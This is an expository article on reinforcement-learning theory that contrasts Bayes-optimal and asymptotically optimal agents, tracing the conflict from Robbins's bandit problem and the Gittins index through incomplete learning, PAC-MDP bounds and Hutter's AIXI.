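# Bayes-optimality and asymptotic optimality in reinforcement learning, and why no agent can have both

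## Two standards for an agent that must learn its world

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, an agent learns to act by trial and error. After each action, it sees what happens and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. The agent starts without knowing how its surroundings work, so it has to spend some time learning, and an action that might teach it something is often not the one it currently believes is best. Researchers call taking such actions exploration, and they use exploitation to mean collecting the best reward the agent knows of.

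Theorists judge these agents by two main standards. An agent is Bayes-optimal if no other way of acting has a higher expected reward under its initial beliefs about which worlds it might be in. An agent is asymptotically optimal if it ends up acting as well as possible in whichever of those worlds it is actually in. A single agent can meet both standards in some narrow settings, but no agent can in a wide enough setting.

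### The loop and its parts

At each time step t, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016), a doctoral thesis that collects much of this theory, gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and the data it sends over a network. The robot's observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether it has reached a set goal. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far.

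A policy is a rule that specifies an action, or a probability for each action, after every possible history, including histories that never occur. Nothing else about the agent matters to the theory, so "agent" and "policy" mean the same thing here. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward after every history and action.

In the general theory, both rules can depend on the whole history. An environment may behave one way for a million steps and then change for good, or give a high reward only to an agent that has taken a particular unpromising action a thousand times in a row. Most work in reinforcement learning excludes such cases. In a bandit problem, the probabilities of the next reward depend only on the action just taken. In a Markov decision process, they depend only on that action and the latest observation.

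The agent does not know which environment it is in. Its designer fixes a set of candidates, the environment class, and assumes that the true environment, written μ, is one of them. A larger class requires weaker assumptions. The most important class for this subject contains all computable environments, those whose probabilities some computer program can calculate. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) argue on philosophical grounds that no larger class is of interest if the physical universe is itself computable, perhaps with some random noise added. Leike points out that the current theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable. The class is infinite, but there are only countably many programs, so one can list its members and give each a weight.

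In this picture, the agent is outside its environment and interacts with it only through actions, observations and rewards. That fits a chess program well, but it fits a robot less well because the robot's computer is part of its environment.

### Value and the effective horizon

An agent that runs forever may collect an infinite total of reward, and infinite totals give no way to rank one policy above another. The usual remedy is a discount function, which attaches a weight γₜ to the reward at each step t, with weights small enough to have a finite sum. Write Γₜ for the weight that remains from step t onwards, γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂ + …, and suppose that it never reaches zero, so that the future always counts for something. The value of a policy π in an environment ν, after a history h that ends just before step t, is then

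V(π, ν | h) = (1/Γₜ) · E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + …],

where E is the expected value when π acts in ν from h onwards. Value is thus a weighted average of future rewards, and it lies between 0 and 1. A policy that will earn 0.5 at every step from now on has value 0.5, whether "now" is step 1 or step 1,000,000.

The second standard needs the division by Γₜ because, without it, every agent would count as optimal in the long run. Under geometric discounting, γₜ = γᵗ for some fixed γ below 1. If γ is 0.99, the largest undivided sum an agent can still earn is 99 at step 1 and about 0.004 at step 1,000. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* points out that such sums shrink to zero for every policy in every environment. The difference between a good policy and a terrible one would therefore shrink to zero too.

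V*(ν | h) is the supremum of the values that policies can achieve in ν from h. If there are finitely many actions and observations and the rewards are bounded, some policy attains it.

The discount function also determines how far ahead an agent has to plan. The effective horizon is the number of future steps that hold all but a small fraction ε of the remaining weight. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, it is 459 steps however old the agent is. With the discount γₜ = 1/(t(t + 1)), which Lattimore and Hutter use in one of their proofs, the remaining weight is Γₜ = 1/t. The effective horizon for the same ε is then 99t steps, which is 99 at the start and 99,000 at step 1,000. Leike lists an intermediate discount whose horizon grows roughly with the square root of the time elapsed.

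These numbers determine how long an agent can search without reward before the search stops being worthwhile. Suppose it can choose between a reward of 0.5 at every step and no reward for a while followed by a reward of 1 at every step forever. With γ = 0.99, the two options are about equally good if the wait is 69 steps, whatever the agent's age. Under the growing horizon, the break-even wait equals the agent's age, so at step 1,000,000 it is a million steps. Lattimore and Hutter consider a growing horizon reasonable because people also generally become less short-sighted as they get older. They have a technical motive too, since the discount function determines whether some kinds of asymptotically optimal agent exist.

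### Prior, posterior and mixture

A Bayesian agent begins with a prior: a weight w(ν) for each environment ν in the class, with all the weights adding up to 1. The weight is the agent's degree of belief that ν is the true environment. As experience comes in, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior,

w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(h) / ξ(h).

Here ν(h) is the probability that ν gives to the observations and rewards in h, given the agent's actions, and ξ(h) is the average of these probabilities over the whole class, weighted by the prior. An environment that made the history likely gains weight relative to those that made it unlikely. Bayes' rule cannot raise a weight of zero, so the theory requires a prior that gives every environment in the class a positive weight. In *AIXIjs*, an accessible introduction to these agents, Aslanides (2016) mentions "Bayes Hell" as an informal name for the situation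 of an agent that has given the true environment zero weight.

The average ξ is called the mixture, and it is itself an environment because it gives a probability for each next observation and reward. Suppose the class contains two environments with equal prior weights. Pulling a lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 in the first and 0.5 in the second, and otherwise gives no reward. In the mixture, the first pull is rewarded with probability 0.7. After three rewarded pulls in a row, the posterior weight of the first environment has risen from 0.5 to about 0.85, and the next pull in the mixture is rewarded with probability about 0.84.

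Two facts about values in the mixture do a great deal of work in this subject. The value of any fixed policy in ξ is the posterior-weighted average of its values in the separate environments:

V(π, ξ | h) = Σ w(ν | h) · V(π, ν | h),

with the sum running over the class. This is linearity, and it holds because an expectation over uncertain environments is an average of the expectations within each. The best value attainable in ξ obeys only an inequality:

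V*(ξ | h) ≤ Σ w(ν | h) · V*(ν | h).

This property is called convexity, and Hutter proves it in one line. By linearity, the value in ξ of a policy that is best in ξ is the weighted average of that policy's values in the separate environments. In each environment, it does at most as well as the policy that is best in that environment.

An example with two levers and two environments shows where the gap comes from. In the first environment, the left lever always gives reward 1 and the right lever 0. In the second, the rewards are reversed. The environments have equal prior weights. The policy "always pull left" has value 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, so its value in the mixture is 0.5. A better policy pulls left once and switches if the reward is 0. With γ = 0.99, it has value 1 in the first environment and 0.99 in the second, so its value in the mixture is 0.995, and no policy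 does better. An agent that knew its environment would get 1 in either, so the missing 0.005 is due to not knowing. The loss is small because one pull reveals the environment and the agent can correct a wrong guess. If the first pull committed the agent permanently, the best value in the mixture would be 0.5.

Linearity also gives a lower bound on the best value in the mixture. Values are never negative, so a policy that is best in ν has a value of at least w(ν | h) · V*(ν | h) in the mixture, and the best value in the mixture is at least as high. For example, if an agent gives a weight of 0.1 to an environment in which it could reach value 1, the best value in its mixture is at least 0.1.

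### Bayes-optimality

A policy is Bayes-optimal if it has the highest possible value in the mixture after every history, that is, if V(π, ξ | h) = V*(ξ | h) for all h. Such an agent plans perfectly for the mixture as if it were a known environment. It has no separate routine for learning, so any exploration it does comes from that planning. In the two-lever case, the first pull gives the agent information as well as a chance of reward, and the Bayes-optimal policy uses that information. Leike warns against treating Bayes-optimal policies as pure exploitation, a habit he admits to having himself. These policies explore exactly as far as the reward they expect to gain by exploring makes up for the reward they expect to lose.

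A Bayes-optimal agent also has no reason to revise its plan. The weight of each reward depends only on the step at which it arrives, not on when the agent plans for it, so maximising expected reward under its current posterior gives the same actions as following the plan that was best under the prior. In principle, the prior therefore determines how the agent will respond to every possible experience.

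### Asymptotic optimality

The second standard ignores how an agent forms its beliefs and looks only at what becomes of it. Fix an environment μ from the class, let the policy π act in it, and write hₜ for the history before step t. The shortfall at step t is

Dₜ = V*(μ | hₜ) − V(π, μ | hₜ),

the difference between the best value available from that point and the value of what the agent is going to do. An asymptotically optimal agent has a shortfall that goes to zero in every environment of the class. Since μ or π may involve chance, there is more than one way for it to do so.

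| Form | Requirement for every environment μ in the class |
|---|---|
| Strong | Dₜ → 0 with probability one |
| In mean | E[Dₜ] → 0 |
| Weak | (D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₜ)/t → 0 with probability one |

The strong form implies both of the others. To see that the weak form is less demanding, take a lever that always pays 1 and a lever that never pays, and an agent that pulls the dud at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Its rewards run

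0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, …

With γ = 0.99, each of those errors means a shortfall of at least 0.01, and the errors never stop, so the agent is not strongly asymptotically optimal. It is not asymptotically optimal in mean either, because nothing here is random and the expected shortfall equals the actual shortfall. But the errors become rare, with 21 in the first 1,048,576 steps. The running average of the shortfall therefore goes to zero, and the agent is weakly asymptotically optimal.

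A different agent passes only the test in mean. Time is divided into stretches that double in length, with the nth running from step 2ⁿ to step 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1. At the start of the nth stretch, the agent decides with probability 1/n to pull the dud lever for the whole stretch. The probability of being in such a bad stretch falls to zero, and so does the expected shortfall. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so with probability one there are infinitely many bad stretches. Each one makes up about half of all the steps so far when it ends, so the running average shortfall keeps returning to around one half.

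Neither the weak form nor the form in mean implies the other, and an agent that satisfies either may still make serious mistakes infinitely often. According to *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016), optimality in mean requires the probability of a bad mistake to go to zero, while weak optimality requires the share of time spent on bad mistakes to go to zero. Lattimore and Hutter, who define the strong and weak forms, concede that the weak one looks somewhat arbitrary, since one could insist on far fewer errors. They chose the least demanding definition of this kind that still made sense to them, partly because they believe an agent must be free to keep making some errors to learn the true environment.

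None of the three forms sets a deadline, so an agent can act badly for its first trillion steps and still satisfy them. A stricter standard, "probably approximately correct" learning, requires the agent to be nearly optimal with high probability after a stated number of steps, but Leike thinks such concrete guarantees are likely impossible for classes as large as these.

### Optimal from here on

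Both values in the shortfall start from hₜ, the history that the agent itself has produced. Asymptotic optimality compares the agent with the best continuation of that history, so reward that earlier mistakes have put out of reach doesn't count against it. Suppose an agent breaks something at step 1, which permanently lowers the highest reward it can get per step from 1 to 0.2. If it then collects 0.2 at every step, its shortfall is zero and it counts as asymptotically optimal in that environment. Lattimore and Hutter point this out about their own definition, and regard it as an unfortunate and apparently unavoidable feature of learning in worlds where some mistakes are permanent.

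Regret does include this loss. Regret after m steps is the expected total undiscounted reward of the best policy for the true environment, followed from the first step, minus that of the agent's own policy. Theorists usually consider a class of environments learnable if some policy has regret that grows more slowly than m in every environment in the class. The agent that broke something at step 1 has a regret of about 800 after 1,000 steps, and its regret grows by another 0.8 with each step.

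### What each standard refers to

Bayes-optimality is subjective in the sense that Bayesians call probability subjective: it depends on a prior, which states somebody's degrees of belief. Two designers who agree on the environment class but start from different priors will generally build different agents, each Bayes-optimal under its designer's prior. Asymptotic optimality doesn't depend on a prior. Whether a policy has it depends only on the environment class and the discount function. Theorists therefore call it objective, although somebody still has to choose the class and the discount.

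Leike considers eight candidate standards for the general problem and concludes that only asymptotic optimality is objective, attainable in such wide classes of environments, and still distinguishes some policies from others. He rejects Bayes-optimality because it depends on the prior. This is a good argument, but it leaves out an advantage of Bayes-optimality, which constrains what the agent does from its first step, while asymptotic optimality doesn't constrain its behavior over any finite number of steps. A designer who has reason to trust a prior and cares about the next thousand steps could sensibly prefer Bayes-optimality.

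The two standards also treat unlikely environments differently. By linearity, an environment with a posterior weight of 0.001 can add at most 0.001 to a policy's value in the mixture, so a Bayes-optimal agent will give up no more than that for the chance of doing well there. Asymptotic optimality requires the shortfall to vanish in every environment in the class, whatever its weight. Laurent Orseau proved, and Leike restates, that the standards conflict for any computable discount function and any countable class that contains all computable environments. If the prior gives positive weight to every environment in such a class, no policy that is Bayes-optimal under that prior is asymptotically optimal in the class, whether in the strong, in-mean or weak sense.

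## Gamblers who settle on the worse machine, 1952 to 2009

The conflict between the two standards first appeared in a problem about tossing coins. *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (Robbins, 1952) considers a player who has two coins with unknown chances of landing heads and wins a dollar for each head. The player tosses one coin at a time and can use all the earlier results to choose the next coin. Learning which coin is better matters only because it helps the player win more money. Robbins saw this as a simplified version of the general question of how people should learn from experience. A National Academy of Sciences memoir (2024) lists such problems as one of two research areas he created between 1951 and 1956. Statisticians later replaced the coins with slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", and called this the multi-armed bandit problem.

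Robbins judged a rule by its long-run loss per toss compared with always tossing the better coin. A player who picks a coin at random and sticks with it can expect to lose up to 50 cents a toss. A player who keeps a coin after heads and switches after tails loses at most about 17 cents a toss. That loss is largest when one coin never lands heads and the other lands heads about 59% of the time.

He then found a rule that brings the loss down to zero for every pair of coins. Before starting, the player draws up two lists of toss numbers that become ever sparser, for example 1, 4, 16, 64, … for coin A and 2, 8, 32, 128, … for coin B. On those tosses the player uses the listed coin, regardless of earlier results. On all others, the player uses the coin with the higher average so far. Each coin gets infinitely many tosses, so both averages converge to the true chances of heads. The listed tosses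 make up a vanishing share of the total, so they don't affect the long-run average winnings, which converge with probability one to those of the better coin.

As defined earlier, this rule is weakly asymptotically optimal. It isn't strongly asymptotically optimal under a fixed discount factor γ, because the scheduled tosses of the worse coin never stop and each one causes a shortfall.

Without the lists, a coin that starts badly may never be tossed again. In *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, Keskin and Zeevi (2017) credit Robbins with noticing this problem and call his remedy forced exploration.

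### The Gittins index

Robbins's player has no prior and doesn't discount future rewards. In the 1970s, John Gittins found the Bayes-optimal policy for a player who has a prior and does discount. In *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, Weber repeats a story about how unlikely this had seemed. Someone asked a well-known researcher what he would say if told that the bandit problem had been solved, and he replied that it was not the sort of problem that can be solved.

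Gittins's solution gives each machine a number, now called its Gittins index, which depends only on that machine's own record:

G = max over τ of E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(τ−1)·r_(τ−1)] / E[1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1)].

Here τ is the round at which the player quits the machine, under some rule that requires at least one play and uses only what the player has seen by then. The numerator is the expected discounted reward up to τ, and the denominator is the expected discounted time. The index is therefore the highest rate of reward the player can get from the machine by choosing when to quit. A machine with a known, constant payout has an index equal to that payout, so the index of an unknown machine is the constant payout that would make the player indifferent between the two machines.

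According to the theorem, always playing the machine with the highest index maximises expected discounted reward if discounting is geometric, the gambler plays one machine per round, and machines don't change while idle.

In Weber's proof, a gambler pays a charge for each play. The charge on a machine starts at its index, which is the most that someone free to quit would agree to pay. Whenever the index falls below the charge, the charge drops to match it, so that continuing to play is just worthwhile. No policy can therefore earn more on average than it pays in charges. The charges on each machine never rise, and their sequence doesn't depend on when the gambler plays the other machines. Since later payments are discounted, paying the highest charges first gives the largest total. Always playing the machine with the highest index does this and also breaks even on average, so no other policy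 has higher expected earnings.

The index rises with uncertainty as well as with a good record. In Weber's table for γ = 0.9, which he applies to drug trials, a drug with counts of 2 successes and 3 failures has an index of 0.5163, and a drug with counts of 6 successes and 7 failures has an index of 0.5156. The doctor should try the first drug next, although the second has the higher estimated success rate.

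### A known machine and an unknown one

Suppose machine A always pays 0.5, while machine B pays 1 with a fixed probability and otherwise pays nothing. That probability is either 0.8 (B is good) or 0.2 (B is bad), and the player initially considers the two equally likely. A win is four times as likely if B is good, and a loss is four times as likely if B is bad. Each win therefore multiplies the odds that B is good by 4 and each loss divides them by 4, so the odds depend only on the number of wins minus the number of losses.

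With γ = 0.9, the figures for B are as follows.

| Wins minus losses on B | Probability that B is good | Expected pay of the next play | Gittins index of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| −1 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| −2 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

In each row, the quitting rule that gives the index is to play B until losses have gained one more on wins. This takes an expected discounted time of 7.87 rounds if B is good and 1.50 if it is bad. In the third row, for example, the index is

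(0.2 × 7.87 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 1.50 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 7.87 + 0.8 × 1.50) ≈ 0.54.

Machine A has an index of 0.5 throughout. The Bayes-optimal player therefore starts with B and stays there even when losses outnumber wins by one, accepting an expected 0.32 on the next play instead of a certain 0.5, because if B is good, the player could benefit from it for many rounds. When losses outnumber wins by two, the index of B falls below 0.5 and the player moves to A. Weber points out that such a move is final. Playing A reveals nothing about B, so the player's beliefs and best action stay the same.

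When B is good, let x be the probability that losses ever gain one on wins. The next play either loses, with probability 0.2, or wins, with probability 0.8, after which losses have to gain two. So x = 0.2 + 0.8x², which has the solutions 1/4 and 1. The correct one is 1/4, because a good B wins more often than it loses and may never fall behind. Losses get two ahead, and the player mistakenly leaves B, with probability (1/4)² = 1/16. A player who looked only at the next round would leave B when losses were one ahead, and would make the mistake with probability 1/4.

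A more patient player makes the mistake less often, but no fixed γ below 1 rules it out. With γ = 0.99, the player leaves once losses outnumber wins by three, which happens on a good machine with probability 1/64. With γ = 0.999, the margin is five and the probability is 1/1024.

### Why leaving is right, and what it costs

When B's losses outnumber its wins by two, the odds that B is good are 1 to 16, so the probability is 1/17. The next play of B has an expected pay of 4/17, or about 0.235, which is 0.265 less than A pays. If this one play revealed for certain whether B is good, and B was good, the player would gain 0.3 in every later round, which at γ = 0.9 is worth 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 in present terms. The chance of this is only 1/17, so the expected gain is about 0.16, less than the 0.265 given up by playing B. A real play gives less information, so its expected gain is even smaller.

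The player also judges the risk correctly. A player always leaves a bad B eventually, and leaves a good one with probability 1/16. Since good and bad are equally likely beforehand, exactly one in 17 of the players who leave is leaving a good machine, which matches their belief.

That one player, though, falls short by an average of 0.3 a round forever, because A pays 0.5 and B would have paid 0.8 on average. The player is therefore not asymptotically optimal in any of the three senses. When B is good, the shortfall and its running average both fail to vanish with probability 1/16, and the expected shortfall approaches 0.3/16, or about 0.019. After a million rounds, a player who left early has lost about 300,000. At the moment of leaving, discounting at γ = 0.9 reduces the total future loss to 3, and the player puts the probability that B is good at 1/17.

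Suppose that after leaving B, the player follows Robbins's remedy and plays it once at rounds 128, 256, 512 and so on. These checks never stop, so the share of wins on B converges to its true value and the player eventually learns whether B is good. If B is bad, the checks lose little, because each loses 0.3 on average and only 13 occur in the first million rounds.

Such a player is not Bayes-optimal. When losses on B outnumber wins by two, the best plan that begins with playing B has a value of about 0.48, while staying with A has a value of 0.5. By the player's own beliefs, each check made in that position is a mistake, though a very small one when valued far enough in advance. If the first check comes 100 rounds after the player leaves B and later checks follow at doubling distances, all the checks together lower the value at the moment of leaving by less than a millionth. A player can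 therefore be very nearly Bayes-optimal at the start and still learn the truth. But the definition of Bayes-optimality used here applies after every history, and the player fails it at round 128, when making the check means giving up at least 0.02 in value.

### Shopkeepers and incomplete learning

Economists met the same problem in pricing. A shopkeeper who doesn't know what customers will pay can treat each possible price as a machine and each customer as a play. Rothschild (1974) used this analogy in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, and *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* extends it to customers who may refuse to buy in order to influence later prices. Rothschild asked whether a seller who discounts the future and follows the optimal Bayesian policy is sure to keep using the best price. Keskin and Zeevi report that the answer is no, because with positive probability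 the seller never identifies that price. Two shops with the same customers and the same prior may therefore charge different prices forever because their first few customers behaved differently.

Later researchers call this incomplete learning. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, extended the result to a general class of bandit problems in which idle machines don't change and the Gittins index gives the optimal policy. The error is permanent because the data are endogenous, meaning that the learner's choices determine which data arrive. A statistician who received results from both machines every round would find the better one under any prior that allowed for that machine being better.

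Machine A's payout is known in the example for simplicity, but the same thing can happen when both machines are unknown. Suppose the better machine has an unlucky start, and its index drops below the other machine's true average payout. The player switches to the other machine, whose index approaches that average as the plays accumulate. Unless that index falls below the better machine's index along the way, the player has no reason to return.

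Incomplete learning isn't inevitable under discounting, however. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, studied a general problem in which the decision-maker can give up immediate reward for information. They proved that under general conditions the decision-maker's beliefs settle, but not necessarily on the truth. In some of their cases, learning everything is optimal. This can happen when every action the decision-maker might settle on keeps giving information about the others. If A's payouts depended on whether B was good, the player could stop playing B and still discover the mistake.

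### How often every machine must be tried

Robbins's lists leave open how often a player should go back. Too many checks waste plays on the worse machine, and too few leave the player with the wrong one for too long. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, found the best possible rate for a player who doesn't discount. They considered rules whose regret after n plays grows more slowly than any positive power of n, whatever the true payout rates are. Under such a rule, the expected number of plays of each inferior machine must grow at least as fast as

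(log n) / I,

where I is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly plays of that machine show that it isn't as good as the best one. If they pay 1 with probabilities p and q, and q is the higher, then I = p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

For machines that pay with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, I is about 0.223, and the formula gives about 62 plays of the worse machine in the first million. For probabilities of 0.75 and 0.8, it gives about 1,870. The requirement is asymptotic, so these figures indicate its size but aren't strict minimums at a million plays.

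The proof compares two worlds that differ only in one machine, which is inferior in the first world and slightly better than all the others in the second. In the first world, the rule has some probability p of neglecting this machine, which means playing it fewer than (1 − δ)(log n)/I times in n plays, for some small δ. With so few plays of the machine, the results are typically at most about n^(1−δ) times as likely in the first world as in the second, so the rule neglects the machine in the second world with probability at least roughly p/n^(1−δ). Neglecting it there means spending nearly all n plays on inferior machines, so the expected number of bad plays is at least about p·n^δ. But the rule's regret must grow more slowly than any power of n in the second world too, so p must go to zero.

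Lai and Robbins also constructed rules that achieve this rate. Their player identifies a leader, the machine with the highest estimated payout among those with a fair share of the plays so far. The player then takes the other machines in turn and computes an upper confidence bound for each, an optimistic estimate of its payout given its record. The player tries the machine if its bound is at least as high as the leader's estimated payout, and otherwise plays the leader. While a machine isn't being played, its bound slowly rises as n grows, so every machine eventually gets another trial. These rules replace Robbins's fixed lists with checks that depend on the evidence.

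The discounting player with machines A and B falls far short of this. When B is good, one such player in 16 stops trying it, so expected regret grows by about 0.019 a round and reaches nearly 19,000 after a million rounds.

The player can settle on the worse machine because the discount factor is fixed. With γ = 0.9, the player leaves B when the odds that it is good fall below 0.190. With γ = 0.99 the threshold is 0.0218, and with γ = 0.999 it is 0.0022. A player who left B at odds of 1 to 16, or 0.0625, would go back if γ later rose to 0.99. A Bayes-optimal player whose effective horizon grows without limit can't leave B for good while there is any chance that it is the better machine.

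In *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (1987), Lai considered players who maximise total reward over a fixed number of plays N. He found that a single class of simple rules based on upper confidence bounds is asymptotically optimal from both the Bayesian and the frequentist point of view as N grows. A long enough horizon can therefore reconcile the two standards in bandit problems, but not in the class of all computable environments.

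### A finite-time standard for Markov decision processes

Bayes-optimal agents also fail PAC-MDP, a version of the "probably approximately correct" standard for Markov decision processes that limits the number of mistakes. Their failure to be asymptotically optimal is therefore not due only to that standard's infinite time horizon.

Let the process have S states and A actions, and let value be the expected total reward over the next H steps. An algorithm is PAC-MDP if, for any ε and δ, with probability at least 1 − δ, its value is within ε of the best possible value in the true process at all but m time steps. The number m must be bounded by a polynomial in S, A, H, 1/ε and 1/δ. The m bad steps may come at any time, even after a long run of good ones. Leike credits Sham Kakade's 2003 doctoral thesis with the first bounds of this kind.

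Algorithms that meet the standard usually rely on optimism. An early example is E³, which Kearns and Singh presented in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). The agent treats any action it has rarely tried in a state as highly rewarding, so it tries the action until it has enough data.

In *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, Kolter and Ng (2009) compared this approach with the Bayesian one. The exact Bayes-optimal policy usually takes too much computation to find, so they proposed an approximation called Bayesian Exploration Bonus (BEB). At each step, BEB plans as if its current average estimate of the process were correct, but adds a bonus of β/(1 + n) to the reward for each action in each state. Here n is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state, plus the number of trials the prior counts for. With β = 2H², the bonus is always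 large enough to cover what the Bayes-optimal policy could gain by learning more.

They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, BEB comes within ε of the Bayes-optimal value at all but about

(S·A·H⁶/ε²) · log(S·A/δ)

steps, up to a constant factor. The usual PAC-MDP bounds they cite are of order S²·A·H⁶/ε³, ignoring logarithms. With ten states and ε = 0.1, the main term is a hundred times smaller for BEB. As Kolter and Ng caution, the two bounds aren't directly comparable, because they measure success against different targets. BEB needs fewer steps because it doesn't have to learn the true process. It only has to reach beliefs that further data would not change enough to matter.

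This limited exploration also makes it fail the PAC-MDP standard. Kolter and Ng proved that no algorithm can meet the standard if its bonus after n trials of an action is at most β/nᵖ, for some constant β and some p above 1/2. Their proof again uses a bandit with one unknown machine. The first action pays 1 with probability 3/4, which the agent doesn't know, and the second always pays a known amount slightly below 3/4. After n trials, the first action's average pay typically differs from 3/4 by an amount proportional to 1/√n. A bonus that shrinks faster than this eventually becomes too small to make up for ordinary bad luck. With probability above 0.15, the first action's average plus its bonus falls below the second action's pay, and the agent then takes the second action forever. A similar algorithm called MBIE-EB meets the standard because its bonus shrinks more slowly, in proportion to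 1/√n.

Kolter and Ng say that the exact Bayes-optimal policy isn't PAC-MDP either. Their theorem covers only algorithms that add an explicit bonus, but the player with machines A and B gives a direct counterexample under discounting, since a bandit is a Markov decision process with a single state. If B is good, then with probability 1/16 the player is 0.3 below the optimal value at infinitely many steps, so no finite bound m on the number of those steps holds with probability 1 − δ when δ is below 1/16.

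This failure can be very small in practice. The proof for BEB requires a difference between the two actions that shrinks as β grows. For H = 6 and the β in the guarantee, the difference is about 0.0007 a step. Kolter and Ng also simulated a five-state chain with two actions and H = 6, averaging the results over 500 trials. Settling on a worse policy was not a serious problem there, and BEB earned more than MBIE-EB when each used the best β they had found for it. They stress that the test was extremely small. Weak priors made little difference to the results, but a strong, mistaken prior hurt performance because it reduced the exploration bonus and gave the agent a poor model of its environment.

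## AIXI and the expectation that it would be optimal everywhere, 2000 to 2005

In 2000, Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* described a Bayes-optimal agent whose prior covers every computable environment, whereas the bandit player's prior covers a handful of possibilities. Hutter named the agent AIξ after ξ, the mixture of environments it uses for planning. Without Greek letters, the name is written AIXI.

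AIXI combines sequential decision theory, which gives the best action for an agent that knows its environment, with a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Solomonoff treated every computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from and gave a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), the chance of writing it by tossing a coin for each bit. A 20-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 30-bit program. Hutter traces the idea back to Epicurus, who advised keeping every explanation that fits, and to Occam's razor, which favours the simple ones.

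### The formula

In AIXI, each program q is a candidate environment. It reads the agent's actions and prints percepts, where a percept eₜ consists of the observation and the reward rₜ at step t. Programs that would have printed something other than what the agent has seen drop out, and the rest keep their relative weights. At step k of a lifetime of m steps, AIXI takes the action

aₖ = arg max_(aₖ) Σ_(eₖ) max_(aₖ₊₁) Σ_(eₖ₊₁) … max_(aₘ) Σ_(eₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ_(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)).

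The last sum runs over the programs q that print e₁ … eₘ when they read a₁ … aₘ, and ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits.

AIXI considers each action available now, each percept that could follow it, the best action after that percept, and so on to step m. It adds up the rewards along each of these futures and weights each sum by the total weight of the programs that reproduce everything seen so far and would also produce that future. It then takes the action with the highest weighted total. Maxima and sums alternate in the formula because the agent chooses its actions but not its percepts, and can base each choice on what it has seen by then.

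The formula also covers environments that involve chance, although each program is deterministic. A lever that pays half the time corresponds to a family of programs that share a short common part and each carry a different list of outcomes. A list for n pulls adds n bits, and there are 2ⁿ such lists, so the family as a whole weighs as much as its common part would alone. According to Hutter, the sum over programs agrees, up to a constant factor, with a mixture over stochastic environments in which ν has weight 2^(−K(ν)). Here K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, is the length of the shortest program that computes it. (Some programs stop printing, so the class also includes environments that may end without warning.)

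No computer can carry out this calculation exactly, and Hutter offered AIXI as a definition of the ideal agent rather than a design. The definition does not fix the lifetime m, and he showed that letting m grow without limit can lead to bad behavior. In his example, an agent can get a run of rewards by first going without reward for about the square root of the run's length. With a lifetime of 10,100 steps, the best plan is to wait 100 steps and then collect 10,000 rewards. An agent with no last step would wait forever and collect nothing. Later work, including Leike's, usually replaces the lifetime with a discount function, which makes AIXI a Bayes-optimal policy as defined earlier.

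*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as maximising expected reward averaged over all computable environments under this prior. That is true by construction, but it does not establish how well AIXI does in the environment it is in.

### What Hutter proved and what he expected

Solomonoff had already answered the corresponding question for prediction, and Hutter extended his result to agents. At each step, the mixture ξ and the true environment μ each assign a probability to the percept that arrives. The expected sum of the squared differences between these probabilities over the agent's entire life is at most about 0.35 · K(μ), plus a constant, so the differences must shrink to zero. If μ has a 100-bit description, the mixture's probability can be wrong by 0.5 at most about 140 times on average, apart from the constant.

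This convergence was Hutter's main reason for his central claim, "we expect AIξ to be universally optimal". He meant that AIXI could learn anything learnable and that no other program could learn significantly faster. He gave no proof, and said it was difficult even to state what one should prove.

His own examples show why acting is harder than predicting. In one, a single action out of 2²⁰, about a million, always gives reward 1 and the others always give 0. Twenty bits are enough to specify the right action, and a predictor that saw the right answer after every guess would soon learn it. An agent that sees only its own reward has to search, and for any order in which it tries the actions, there is an environment in which it fails 1,048,575 times before finding the right one. In another example, the first action leads either to "heaven", with reward 1 forever, or to "hell", with reward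 0 forever. The agent can't know in advance which action leads where, so no agent can do well both in this environment and in the version with the actions swapped.

Hutter therefore proposed a weaker standard, which checks at each step of AIXI's own history whether an agent that knew μ would have acted differently at that point. He wrote that AIXI would deserve to be called asymptotically optimal if the expected share of such wrong decisions went to zero. Under this standard, the wrong turn into hell counts as a single error. He claimed that AIXI, with a horizon that grows without limit, meets the standard in every environment "of relevance", a qualifier he added because AIXI might fail to meet it in some strange environment.

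Hutter also saw a gap in the argument, because the mixture's predictions converge only for the actions AIXI takes. To choose well, AIXI also needs accurate predictions for the actions it rejects. Hutter could close the gap for a bounded horizon by assuming that errors about rejected actions are at most a constant times the errors about chosen ones, but he conceded that some relevant environments violate this assumption.

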